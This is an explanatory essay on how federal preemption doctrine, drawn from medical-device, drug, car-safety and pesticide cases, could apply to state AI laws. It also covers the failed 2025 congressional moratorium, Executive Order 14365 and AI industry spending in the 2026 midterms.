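# Federal preemption and the fight over state AI laws

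## How federal law displaces state law and injury lawsuits

Forty-one American states passed 107 laws dealing directly with artificial intelligence in 2024, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). Since 2025, the White House, members of Congress and parts of the AI industry have tried to stop or narrow such laws.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by valid federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow it even when their own state's law conflicts with it. In the AI dispute, preemption matters because it can override state statutes and regulations and can also stop an injured person from suing the maker of a product. It reaches such suits because negligence and product liability law in the United States is mostly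 state law, much of it made by judges. The Supreme Court has addressed when federal law blocks these suits mostly in cases about catheters, pills, airbags and weedkiller, and an AI company facing such a suit would argue from those cases.

### The forms of preemption

*Federal Preemption* (2023), a Congressional Research Service report, divides the doctrine into express and implied preemption. Congress expressly preempts state law by stating in a statute that federal law displaces it. For instance, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier," and the Supreme Court relied on those words to stop a state from enforcing guidelines on how airlines advertise fares.

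Implied preemption is a matter of inference, and it comes in several forms:

- **Field preemption** occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that courts conclude Congress left the states no room. In 1941 the Court held that the federal system for registering foreigners displaced a Pennsylvania law that made them register with the state as well and carry a state identity card.
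- **Impossibility preemption** occurs when nobody could obey both laws. The Court's own illustration is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7 percent oil alongside a state ban on avocados with less than 8 percent.
- **Obstacle preemption** occurs when a person could obey both laws but the state law would frustrate what Congress set out to do. Massachusetts once restricted its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. The Court held that this interfered with a federal sanctions law that left the President free to adjust the pressure.

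Courts also apply a presumption against preemption. They assume that federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare "unless that was the clear and manifest purpose of Congress." The Supreme Court stated the rule in 1947 and has applied it on and off since. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences*, a 2005 pesticide case, it wrote that when a preemption clause has two plausible readings, courts must choose the one that disfavors preemption. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply when a statute contains an express preemption clause. By 2023 at least four federal appeals courts had stopped using the presumption in such cases, while another still used it in areas that states have historically regulated.

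The majority in the Court's June 2026 ruling on pesticide warnings discussed *Bates* but never mentioned the presumption, as the law firm Reed Smith pointed out in *Supreme Court Roundup Decision*. A state defending its AI law against a clearly worded federal preemption clause can expect little help from the presumption. It carries more weight where Congress wrote no such clause, but the Court has several times found preemption there without mentioning it.

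### A burst catheter

The Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) is the leading case on whether federal approval of a product protects its maker from injury suits. In 1996, shortly after Charles Riegel had a heart attack, a doctor tried to widen one of his coronary arteries with a Medtronic balloon catheter. The label advised against using the device in arteries as calcified as Riegel's and set a maximum pressure of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued, alleging that the catheter's design, labeling and manufacture violated New York's common law, the judge-made rules that include negligence and strict liability (liability for a defective product without proof of carelessness).

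Medtronic's defense rested on a section of the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, 21 U.S.C. 360k(a). That section forbids a state to maintain any requirement for a medical device that is "different from, or in addition to, any requirement applicable under this chapter" and that relates to the device's safety or effectiveness, or to another matter that the federal requirement covers. This ban applies only if state and federal law both impose requirements on the device, so the Court had to decide whether they did.

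On the federal side, Medtronic pointed to premarket approval, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) most demanding process for allowing a device onto the market. The manufacturer submits an application, typically several volumes long, with full reports of the safety and effectiveness studies, a description of the components and manufacturing methods, and the proposed label. The agency spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application. It weighs probable benefits against probable risks and may approve a very dangerous device if the benefits are large enough. It once approved a heart pump for children although fewer than half of those who used it survived. After approval, the manufacturer needs the agency's permission for any change to the design, manufacturing process or label that affects safety. The Court held that premarket approval is a federal requirement because the FDA had examined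 this particular catheter for safety and then required Medtronic to make it almost exactly as approved.

Twelve years earlier the same company had lost a similar argument in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), over a device that had reached the market by an easier route. A new device can skip premarket approval if the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to one that is already exempt, such as a device on sale before the 1976 statute. This review took an average of 20 hours, according to the *Lohr* opinion. The Court described it as "focused on equivalence, not safety" and treated clearance as an exemption from safety review. Medtronic also had to follow federal rules on labeling and manufacturing, but those applied to nearly every device, and the Court found them too generic to displace the negligence and strict-liability claims in that case. The easier route is also far more common. In 2005 the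 FDA cleared 3,148 devices through it and gave premarket approval to 32.

On the state side, the Riegels argued that New York's general duties of care apply to every product and are therefore not requirements "with respect to" medical devices. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, disagreed. He reasoned that a verdict for the plaintiff establishes that the manufacturer broke a legal duty, and that the threat of damages governs its conduct much as a regulation would. He added that the FDA weighs the lives a device saves against the harm it does, while a jury sees only the injured patient because the patients who benefited are not in court. He therefore thought it would be odd to bar a state legislature from setting its own device requirements but let a single jury do so.

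The vote was 8 to 1. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, argued that Congress wrote the clause to stop states from running their own approval systems, as California had begun to do, and never meant to end injury suits. By early 1976, users of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and deaths, had filed more than 500 lawsuits. Congress knew about these suits, gave no sign that it wanted to end them, and created no federal compensation to replace them. Ginsburg had the better argument about the history. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted her account of why Congress acted but still voted with the majority, because the clause's wording covered more than its drafters had foreseen. A preemption clause for AI could likewise block lawsuits that its drafters did not intend to block.

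*Riegel* still allows one kind of suit, which lawyers call a parallel claim. The clause displaces only state requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them, so a state may award damages for a breach of the federal rules. For example, a patient could sue if a factory departed from the specifications the FDA had approved. The trial court had left a manufacturing claim of that kind open to the Riegels. They argued that their other claims were parallel too, but raised the point too late for the Supreme Court to consider it.

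### Drug labels

Congress wrote no comparable clause for prescription drugs, so drug manufacturers usually have to argue impossibility. According to the Congressional Research Service, the outcome has depended on whether the manufacturer could have changed its label on its own. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a suit over a brand-name drug proceed because federal rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen its warning without waiting for the FDA, so it could have complied with both those rules and the state duty to warn. Under *Wyeth*, a manufacturer with that option can establish impossibility only with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. A 2019 decision requires the manufacturer to show that it fully informed the agency of the reasons for the warning and that the agency still refused.

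A generic drug must carry the same label as its brand-name original, and its manufacturer cannot change that label alone. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court held that this made it impossible to obey a state duty to add a warning. The plaintiffs argued that the company could have asked the FDA to change the brand-name label, and the generic label with it, but the Court answered that a company that needs the government's "special permission and assistance" cannot comply independently. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), it also rejected the argument that a manufacturer could obey both state and federal law by taking the drug off the market, because accepting it would defeat almost every impossibility defense.

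The combined result is hard to defend as policy. Two patients who take equivalent pills with identical labels have different rights to sue, depending on which company made the pill. Still, the test is fairly predictable. The less freedom federal law leaves a company to make its product safer, the stronger the company's defense.

### Car parts and self-driving cars

Federal car-safety law contains an express preemption clause and a savings clause, which preserves some state law. The preemption clause bars a state from setting its own standard for any aspect of a car's performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two standards are identical. Under the savings clause, complying with a federal standard does not "exempt any person from any liability under common law."

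In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a suit over a car without a driver's airbag, the Court read the two clauses together and concluded that the statute did not expressly bar the claim. It still found the claim preempted, because a state-law duty to install an airbag would have been an obstacle to the Department of Transportation's plan. The department had deliberately let carmakers install a "variety and mix" of passive restraints, meaning devices such as airbags that protect people automatically, in order to hold down costs, encourage new technology and let the public get used to airbags gradually.

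*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) raised a similar question. A federal standard let carmakers choose between two types of seatbelt for certain rear seats, and the plaintiffs argued that Mazda should have chosen the other one. This time the Court allowed the suit, because the department had offered the choice for fairly minor reasons of design and cost, and keeping it open was not a significant aim of the regulation.

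*Geier* and *Williamson* are likely to matter more than *Riegel* for self-driving cars. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency approves each model before sale, so a company whose driving software causes a crash ordinarily has no approval to invoke. If no federal standard covers how the software must detect pedestrians, the savings clause preserves suits for negligence and defective design, and the company has no federal policy choice to cite against them. Suppose instead that the Department of Transportation wrote a standard allowing either cameras or laser sensors, and explained that it wanted competing designs on the road while the technology matured. A suit claiming that every such car needs laser sensors would then resemble *Geier*. If the department had allowed both merely because neither seemed worth the extra cost of requiring it, the suit would look more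 like *Williamson*. The reasons an agency publishes with a rule can therefore strongly affect whether an industry is shielded from lawsuits.

### The Roundup ruling of 2026

John Durnell used the weedkiller Roundup for about twenty years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. His suit was one of thousands, Michigan Public reported in *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly concluded since 1991 that glyphosate, the active ingredient, is not likely to cause cancer, and has approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, wording nearly identical to that of the medical-device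 clause.

In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), seven Supreme Court justices held that the statute expressly preempted the claim. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion closely follows *Riegel*, which he called "dispositive." Before registering a pesticide, the EPA must determine that the label contains every necessary warning, and the manufacturer must then use that label until the agency approves or orders a change.

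Durnell's best argument was that he had brought a parallel claim, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson accepted it in a dissent that Justice Neil Gorsuch joined. Federal law prohibits the sale of a pesticide whose label lacks a necessary warning, and in Jackson's view Missouri law required nothing more. Under the federal statute, registration is also no defense to a charge of violating that prohibition. Jackson noted that the EPA once penalized Monsanto over a Roundup label the agency had approved, because the product could leak onto the user. Kavanaugh answered that the comparison worked at "far too high a level of generality." Monsanto was relying on the EPA's specific determination that the label needed no cancer warning, not merely on registration.

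The ruling covers only labels. *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that states may still regulate pesticides more strictly than the EPA does in other ways. The majority noted that a state could ban a pesticide outright.

*Durnell* leaves the existing rules in place but makes parallel claims harder to bring. It did not reach implied preemption, so the drug and car precedents are unchanged. A plaintiff may show that state law imposes the same broad duty as federal law, such as a duty to warn adequately, but will now lose if an agency with authority over the question has decided that the particular warning is unnecessary. The majority also explained why the claims in *Bates* had fared better. Those plaintiffs complained that a pesticide had stunted their crops. The EPA does not review a pesticide's effectiveness when it registers one, so its approval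 did not displace state law on that subject.

Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority but wrote separately to question whether an agency's decision, as distinct from a statute, can count as supreme federal "Law." No other justice signed his opinion. If a majority ever held that it cannot, the ruling would threaten any AI regime in which Congress left the main decisions to an agency.

### Two ways to regulate an AI model

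Whether federal approval of an AI model would bar injury suits depends first on the wording of the statute. A clause that displaces state "requirements" normally covers jury verdicts, but one that displaces a state "law or regulation" may not. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the latter phrase in a boat-safety statute covered only statutes and regulations, and it allowed an injury suit to proceed. A clause modeled on the airline statute, displacing state laws "related to" the safety of AI models, could reach further than either because it would apply based on the state law's subject, regardless of how that law compared with federal requirements.

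If Congress copied the medical-device clause, the depth of the federal review would decide most cases. For example, an agency might have to approve each new model before release. The developer would submit its test results, safeguards and proposed user warnings. The agency would weigh benefits against risks, and the developer would need its permission for any later change that affected safety. A user injured by following the model's advice about combining two medicines might then sue, arguing that a careful developer would have trained the model to refuse. Under *Riegel* and *Durnell* the suit would probably fail, provided the agency had reviewed how the model handled medical questions. If the agency had tested only for help with weapons and hacking, the user could cite *Bates* to argue that the approval settled nothing about medicines. The user could also bring a parallel claim if the developer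 had released the model with weaker safeguards than the agency approved.

This arrangement would be harder to apply to software than to catheters. Medtronic changed its catheter's label twice in the two years after approval and got the FDA's permission each time. AI developers revise their products far more often, and a court would have to ask whether the agency had examined the version that gave the advice. If Congress required approval but wrote no preemption clause, the drug cases would probably govern. A developer free to tighten its safeguards without the agency's permission would be in Wyeth's position, and one that had to wait for the agency would be closer to a generic manufacturer.

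If a federal statute instead merely required developers to publish a safety plan, much as California's SB 53 does, and included the same preemption clause, the injured user's suit would very likely go ahead. The federal requirement would concern publication. No official would have judged the model safe, and federal law would not require the developer to build it in any particular form, just as the Court found no such design requirement in *Lohr*. The clause might still defeat a narrower claim that the plan should have disclosed a risk the federal rules did not require it to mention. And if an agency began to review the plans and rule that particular safeguards were unnecessary, developers could start to build a *Durnell* defense for each of those safeguards.

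## The 2025 attempt to bar state AI laws without federal rules

In May 2025, House Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years without creating federal AI rules. They put this moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill at the center of President Donald Trump's agenda. The Senate removed it on July 1.

### What the House bill barred

The moratorium was section 43201(c) of the bill. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) quotes the original wording, which barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years after enactment. The version the House passed covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" them. States could still have passed AI laws, but they could not have enforced new or existing ones until 2035.

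The bill's definitions made the ban very broad. It defined an automated decision system as any computational process, including ordinary statistical modeling, whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. A formula that a bank has used for decades to rate borrowers would qualify. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, Alvarez (2025) argues that the bill's terms could apply to virtually any computational tool. The criticism is fair, though Alvarez wrote for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium.

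The bill exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI or speed its adoption. It also exempted generally applicable laws, as long as they treated AI like other technology that does comparable work, so an ordinary negligence suit over a faulty AI product could probably have gone ahead. Before passing the bill, the House added an exemption for provisions that carry criminal penalties. None of these exemptions would have covered Colorado's AI Act. As enacted in 2024, that law singled out AI and required developers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job or a home.

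Other laws would have been harder to classify. Alvarez points out that the bill blocked state laws that regulate AI and allowed those that facilitate it, although many laws do both. For example, a state might license driverless taxis on condition that their owners carry extra insurance. A company that disliked the insurance rule could have argued in court that the rule was a restriction, and the state would have answered that there would be no driverless taxis without the license.

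The bill would have blocked state AI laws without setting a federal safety standard, requiring disclosures or directing any agency to write rules. The rest of the section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement, even when it mainly wants to stop one state. When Vermont began requiring labels on genetically modified food in 2016, Congress overrode the law within weeks, but it also created a national labeling standard, though one far weaker than Vermont's.

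### From the House vote to 99–1

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the bill contained the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

The Senate considered the bill under budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass tax and spending measures. Most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. The Byrd rule keeps reconciliation to budget matters by letting any senator object to a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or that changes it only incidentally. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether an objection is valid, and overriding a valid one takes 60 votes. The House text was easy to challenge under this rule because a ban on state laws, by itself, neither raises nor spends federal money.

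Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore proposed making the moratorium a condition of the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which gives states $42.5 billion to extend high-speed internet. He also proposed adding $500 million to the program. According to Alvarez, the first Senate draft mentioned BEAD only in passing and would still have bound every state. Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to the money after the parliamentarian raised concerns. The Senate text also dropped the exemption for criminal laws. Alvarez warns that this could have blocked a Utah statute that extends the crime of possessing child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

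Cruz argued that state regulation would hold back the growth of the AI market. State officials from both parties objected. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against the House version, complaining that Congress would remove existing protections without adding any of its own. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) recounts that more than 260 state legislators called the measure "reckless." In late June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Senate and House leaders to drop it. They supported most of the bill but saw this part as an intrusion on the states. Part of the industry also opposed the measure. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" in *The New York Times*.

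Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's 2024 ban on using AI to imitate musicians' voices without permission. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But a law kept its exemption only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics expected companies to argue that almost any law did. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and moved to strike the moratorium. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Cruz in the majority and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

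The vote shows that few senators would fight for a ban that came without federal protections, but it does not measure opinion on preemption itself. The clearest sign is that Cruz voted against his own proposal. By then the compromise had collapsed, and a senator who wanted a different ban, or wanted the rest of the bill passed quickly, had little reason to defend this one. Blackburn did not reject preemption either. She said Congress should not block the states until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation", such as an online privacy law. Alvarez, who wanted the moratorium to fail, also attributes the result to bad drafting and the awkward changes that reconciliation required.

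### The commandeering objection

If the House version had become law, states would probably have challenged it under *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 Supreme Court case about a 1992 federal statute that forbade states to authorize sports betting. New Jersey had repealed some of its own prohibitions so that its casinos and racetracks could take bets, and the sports leagues sued. The Court struck down the federal ban, holding that Congress may not order a state to refrain from passing a law. It had already held in the 1990s that Congress may not order states to pass laws or make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. Lawyers call this limit on Congress the anti-commandeering rule.

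Applied to the moratorium, the argument has four steps:

1. The Constitution gives Congress a limited list of powers. They allow it to regulate people and companies, but not to give orders to state governments.
2. Preemption respects this limit only if it meets two conditions. The federal provision must rest on one of the listed powers, and the Supremacy Clause is not one of them, since it merely settles which law prevails. The provision must also be best read as regulating private actors and not states.
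3. Section 43201(c) placed no duty on any AI company. It addressed states and told them not to enforce their laws.
4. It was therefore an order to state governments, not valid preemption.

Congress's power over interstate commerce easily covers AI models sold across the country, so the argument depends on the third step. Fu and Phillips-Robins read *Murphy* strictly, to mean that Congress may not bar states from regulating a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates the companies involved.

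The best reply comes from *Murphy* itself. The sports leagues had cited the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, whose preemption clause also addresses only the states. Justice Samuel Alito answered that courts should look past the phrasing, because in substance the clause gives airlines "a federal right to engage in certain conduct" subject only to federal constraints. A law that gives private companies such a right counts as regulating private actors. Defenders of the moratorium could say that it gave AI companies a similar ten-year right to build and sell their products free of state AI rules.

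Most of what the House text covered is better read as preemption than as commandeering. The airline law forbids states to "enact or enforce" the laws it displaces, while the moratorium forbade only enforcement, which is what preemption ordinarily prevents. The betting statute gave casinos no right to take bets, and a state that kept its prohibition was doing what Congress wanted. Under the moratorium, by contrast, a developer sued by Colorado's attorney general could have cited the federal law as a defense. Alvarez objects that private companies, as well as the federal government, could have gone to court to enforce the moratorium. That may be a good objection to the policy, but it supports the view that the companies held a right. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 is also a precedent for a ban with no federal substitute, because it bars states from taxing internet access and Congress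 did not replace those taxes with a federal one. Alvarez correctly replies that this law dealt with one well-defined activity, but breadth alone does not turn preemption into commandeering.

Hung argues that the moratorium strained the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to Congress, because it displaced state laws whether or not they conflicted with federal ones. But express preemption regularly does that. The lack of any federal AI rules is a more serious problem. Airlines stayed under detailed federal safety rules when they were freed from state economic regulation, whereas AI companies would have been subject only to general federal law, such as the statutes on consumer fraud and discrimination. The Court did not explain in *Murphy* how much federal regulation has to accompany a right to be free of state regulation, and a judge who took Alito's phrase about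 federal constraints literally could have sided with the states.

The reading doesn't work when a state regulates itself. Alvarez gives the example of a legislature that sets rules for how state judges use AI to draft opinions. Blocking such a rule frees no company to do anything and only tells the state how to run its courts. Judges would probably have refused to apply the moratorium there. The Supreme Court interpreted a telecommunications law similarly in 2004, when it held that a clause protecting "any entity" from state barriers did not stop Missouri from keeping its cities out of the telephone business.

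### Broadband money as a condition

Attaching the moratorium to a grant was meant to satisfy the Byrd rule. It also offered a way around *Murphy*, because a state that dislikes a condition can turn down the money and keep its laws.

The Supreme Court set out the limits on such conditions in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), which upheld a federal law withholding 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The spending must serve the general welfare, and the condition must be unambiguous, relate to the purpose of the program, and not require the state to violate the Constitution. The Court also warned that pressure could at some point become compulsion. South Dakota was far from that point, since it stood to lose less than half of one percent of its budget.

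The Court first found that a federal funding condition unconstitutionally compelled states in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act told states to extend Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, to many more adults or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money, which was over 10 percent of a typical state's budget. Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head," and seven justices found it unconstitutional. Roberts added that states could not have foreseen such a condition when they joined the program decades earlier.

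How the Senate version would have fared depends on which money was at risk, which its supporters and critics disputed. Cruz's side said the condition applied only to states that accepted part of the new $500 million. Alvarez concluded that the revised text probably applied to the full $42.5 billion.

If Cruz was right, the condition was probably constitutional. The new money averaged about $9 million for each of the 56 states and territories in the program, and any of them could have done without it. A court might have asked what broadband has to do with AI regulation, but the Supreme Court accepted a fairly loose connection between highways and the drinking age in *Dole*.

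If Alvarez was right, the states had a much better case, mainly because of the condition's timing and ambiguity rather than the amount of money. The whole program averages about $760 million per state or territory, paid once, and adds up to roughly 1.5 percent of what all the states spend in a single year, which is closer to *Dole* than to Medicaid. But the Commerce Department had announced every state's share in 2023, and states had spent two years planning networks around the money, so Congress would have been adding an unrelated condition to an offer they had already accepted. The ambiguity was a separate problem, because a condition must be clear enough for a state to know what it is agreeing to, and senators themselves could not agree on what this one meant.

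Alvarez also argues that the revised text still contained a blanket ban that applied whether or not a state took the money. If so, the ban was not really a grant condition, and its defenders would again have had to argue about *Murphy*.

### Two more tries in 2025

In September 2025, Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would have let AI companies ask the White House to suspend federal regulations that hindered them, for two years at a time. The bill would not have displaced any state law, but Cruz released it alongside a broader legislative framework that again proposed to restrict state AI laws.

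In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders wanted to put a ban on state AI laws into the annual defense authorization bill, which often carries unrelated measures. Trump endorsed the idea a day later and called for "one Federal Standard." Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called it "a poison pill," Quinlan reported. Defense bills do not go through reconciliation, so the ban would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. Negotiators left it out of the final bill, and Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December instead.

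### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

Large AI companies and their trade associations lobbied for the moratorium, according to Alvarez, and had asked the White House for preemption earlier in 2025. Some smaller firms also complained about the cost of following many different state laws. After the Senate vote, both the industry and opponents of preemption turned to influencing elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors donated more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms.

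Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. These gifts were nearly everything the network's main committee raised. Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the committee reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

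The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its parent organization, the nonprofit Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. In June 2026 it said it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Sledge (2026) writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its gifts on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, since Anthropic's gifts can pay for the group's other work and free up other donations for campaigns. Anthropic's employees also gave about $3.2 million directly to the network's super PACs, including $1 million from Amodei, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

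Meta concentrated on state politics, where it could try to influence AI laws before they passed. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists a $45 million Meta committee, a $20 million Meta committee and two smaller state committees. According to the tracker, Meta had spent only $1.9 million of this money by June 22, 2026.

Federal filings show what the other two networks spent on congressional races. The figures below come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and, for the Public First network, Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, which cover spending through December 1, 2026.

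| Committee | Network | Spent on races | Largest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future | $18.7 million | $8.2 million against Alex Bores |
| American Mission | Leading the Future | $16.3 million | About $2.7 million for Darline Graham |
| Building the Future | Leading the Future | $2.5 million | All of it for Darline Graham |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First | $18.5 million | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
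| Defending Our Values PAC | Public First | $7.9 million | $1.5 million for Carlos De La Cruz |

Leading the Future thus spent $37.6 million in all, and Public First about $26.4 million.

The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most advanced AI models. The two networks spent more than $23 million on his candidacy, and he lost. Leading the Future could claim to have punished a prominent supporter of AI regulation, but it gained little in policy. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

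Leading the Future's other primary results were less impressive than they look. CNBC counted 25 winners among the 28 candidates it had backed, with two elections still to come. But several of the winners were sitting members of Congress who would probably have won anyway. Jesse Jackson Jr., who was trying to regain a House seat in Illinois, lost despite $1.4 million in support.

Both networks largely avoided close races in the general election. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to such races. The main exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where Leading the Future's committees spent $5.2 million for the Republican, Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline," became the first Democrat to win a Senate election in the state since 1998. Public First's Democratic committee did better in Colorado, where it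 spent about $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman who lost his seat.

Democrats took control of Congress, so AI money cannot explain most of these defeats. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes local opposition to data centers as one of the main issues of the campaign. Few voters were choosing between state and federal AI rules. Still, the industry had hoped to make politicians afraid of its money, and its own leaders doubted that this had worked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed that doubt in October, before the results were known. Leading the Future finished the cycle with just over $20 million left.

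## Challenging state AI laws without a new statute

An executive order can override state law only if the president is using a power granted by the Constitution, a federal statute or a treaty, because those are the sources of law that the Supremacy Clause covers. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow an international court's ruling on foreign prisoners, and Texas refused. The Court sided with Texas because neither Congress nor the treaties involved had given Bush that power.

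Federal agencies face the same limit. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to override state rules on how telephone companies write off equipment costs when setting local rates. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that Congress had left that subject to the states, and wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress grants it power. An agency that stays within its powers can preempt state law, as the Department of Transportation did with its airbag rule in *Geier*.

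### Executive Order 14365

The administration first set out its approach in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, three weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium. The plan recommended steering AI-related grants away from states with burdensome AI rules and asked the FCC to examine whether such rules interfered with the agency's work. Trump turned these ideas into instructions on December 11, 2025, in Executive Order 14365. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy but does not declare any state law void.

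Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department created it on January 9, 2026. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted that no other agency had met its deadline.

The task force has to persuade a judge to strike down a state law. The order suggests arguing that the state is unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt its law. LawAI points out that the order also leaves the department free to use any other legal theory. The preemption argument is weak for now because few federal regulations deal with AI models.

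The department may also lack the right to bring some of these cases. Courts let the United States sue a state to protect federal laws and operations. But in 1980 a federal appeals court held that, without permission from Congress, the Attorney General could not sue Philadelphia over violations of its residents' constitutional rights. On that reasoning, the department would struggle to sue a state over the free-speech rights of AI companies, which can afford to bring their own lawsuits.

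The order gave the Commerce Department until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list must include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Commerce needs little legal power to publish its opinion of state laws, and the list would not suspend any of them, but other parts of the order depend on it. Commerce had not published the list by June.

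One of those parts requires the FCC chairman to open a proceeding, within 90 days of the list's publication, on whether to adopt a national disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) explains that the 90 days do not start until Commerce acts. The FCC had already raised state AI laws in a 2025 proceeding on barriers to building wireline networks, and EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) says that the privacy advocacy group objected then too.

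A disclosure standard from the FCC would threaten laws like SB 53 more directly than anything else in the order, but the agency probably lacks the authority to issue one. Congress gave it authority over communication by wire and radio, and offering a chatbot over the internet does not make a company a telephone carrier. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a comparable attempt at preemption. The FCC had given up its authority to make internet providers treat all traffic equally, then tried to stop states from imposing that duty. The court held that the agency cannot preempt state laws in an area it has no power to regulate.

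### Broadband money without Congress

Senator Cruz had asked Congress to tie BEAD broadband money to state AI laws, and Trump's order told the Commerce Department to do so without new legislation. The order covers "non-deployment" funds, the roughly $21 billion left over after the first round of network construction awards. States with laws listed as onerous would lose access to this money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

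Federal law may not let the Commerce Department deny states leftover money from the BEAD broadband program because of their AI laws. The Spending Clause tests limit the conditions that Congress can attach to a grant, but an agency must first show that Congress authorized it to attach the condition. In 2018, a federal appeals court ruled against Trump's earlier attempt to cut off grants to cities that limited their cooperation with immigration authorities, because Congress had not authorized it. The BEAD statute lets states spend the leftover money on purposes such as broadband mapping and adoption. It also permits "any use determined necessary" by the agency to advance the program's goals, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). That wording lets Commerce decide what the money may buy, but it does not expressly let the department exclude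 a state because of its AI laws.

To connect state AI laws to broadband, the order requires the Commerce Department to explain how conflicting state AI laws endanger broadband networks. That will be hard to do convincingly, because a fiber-optic cable in rural Colorado works equally well whether or not the state regulates hiring software.

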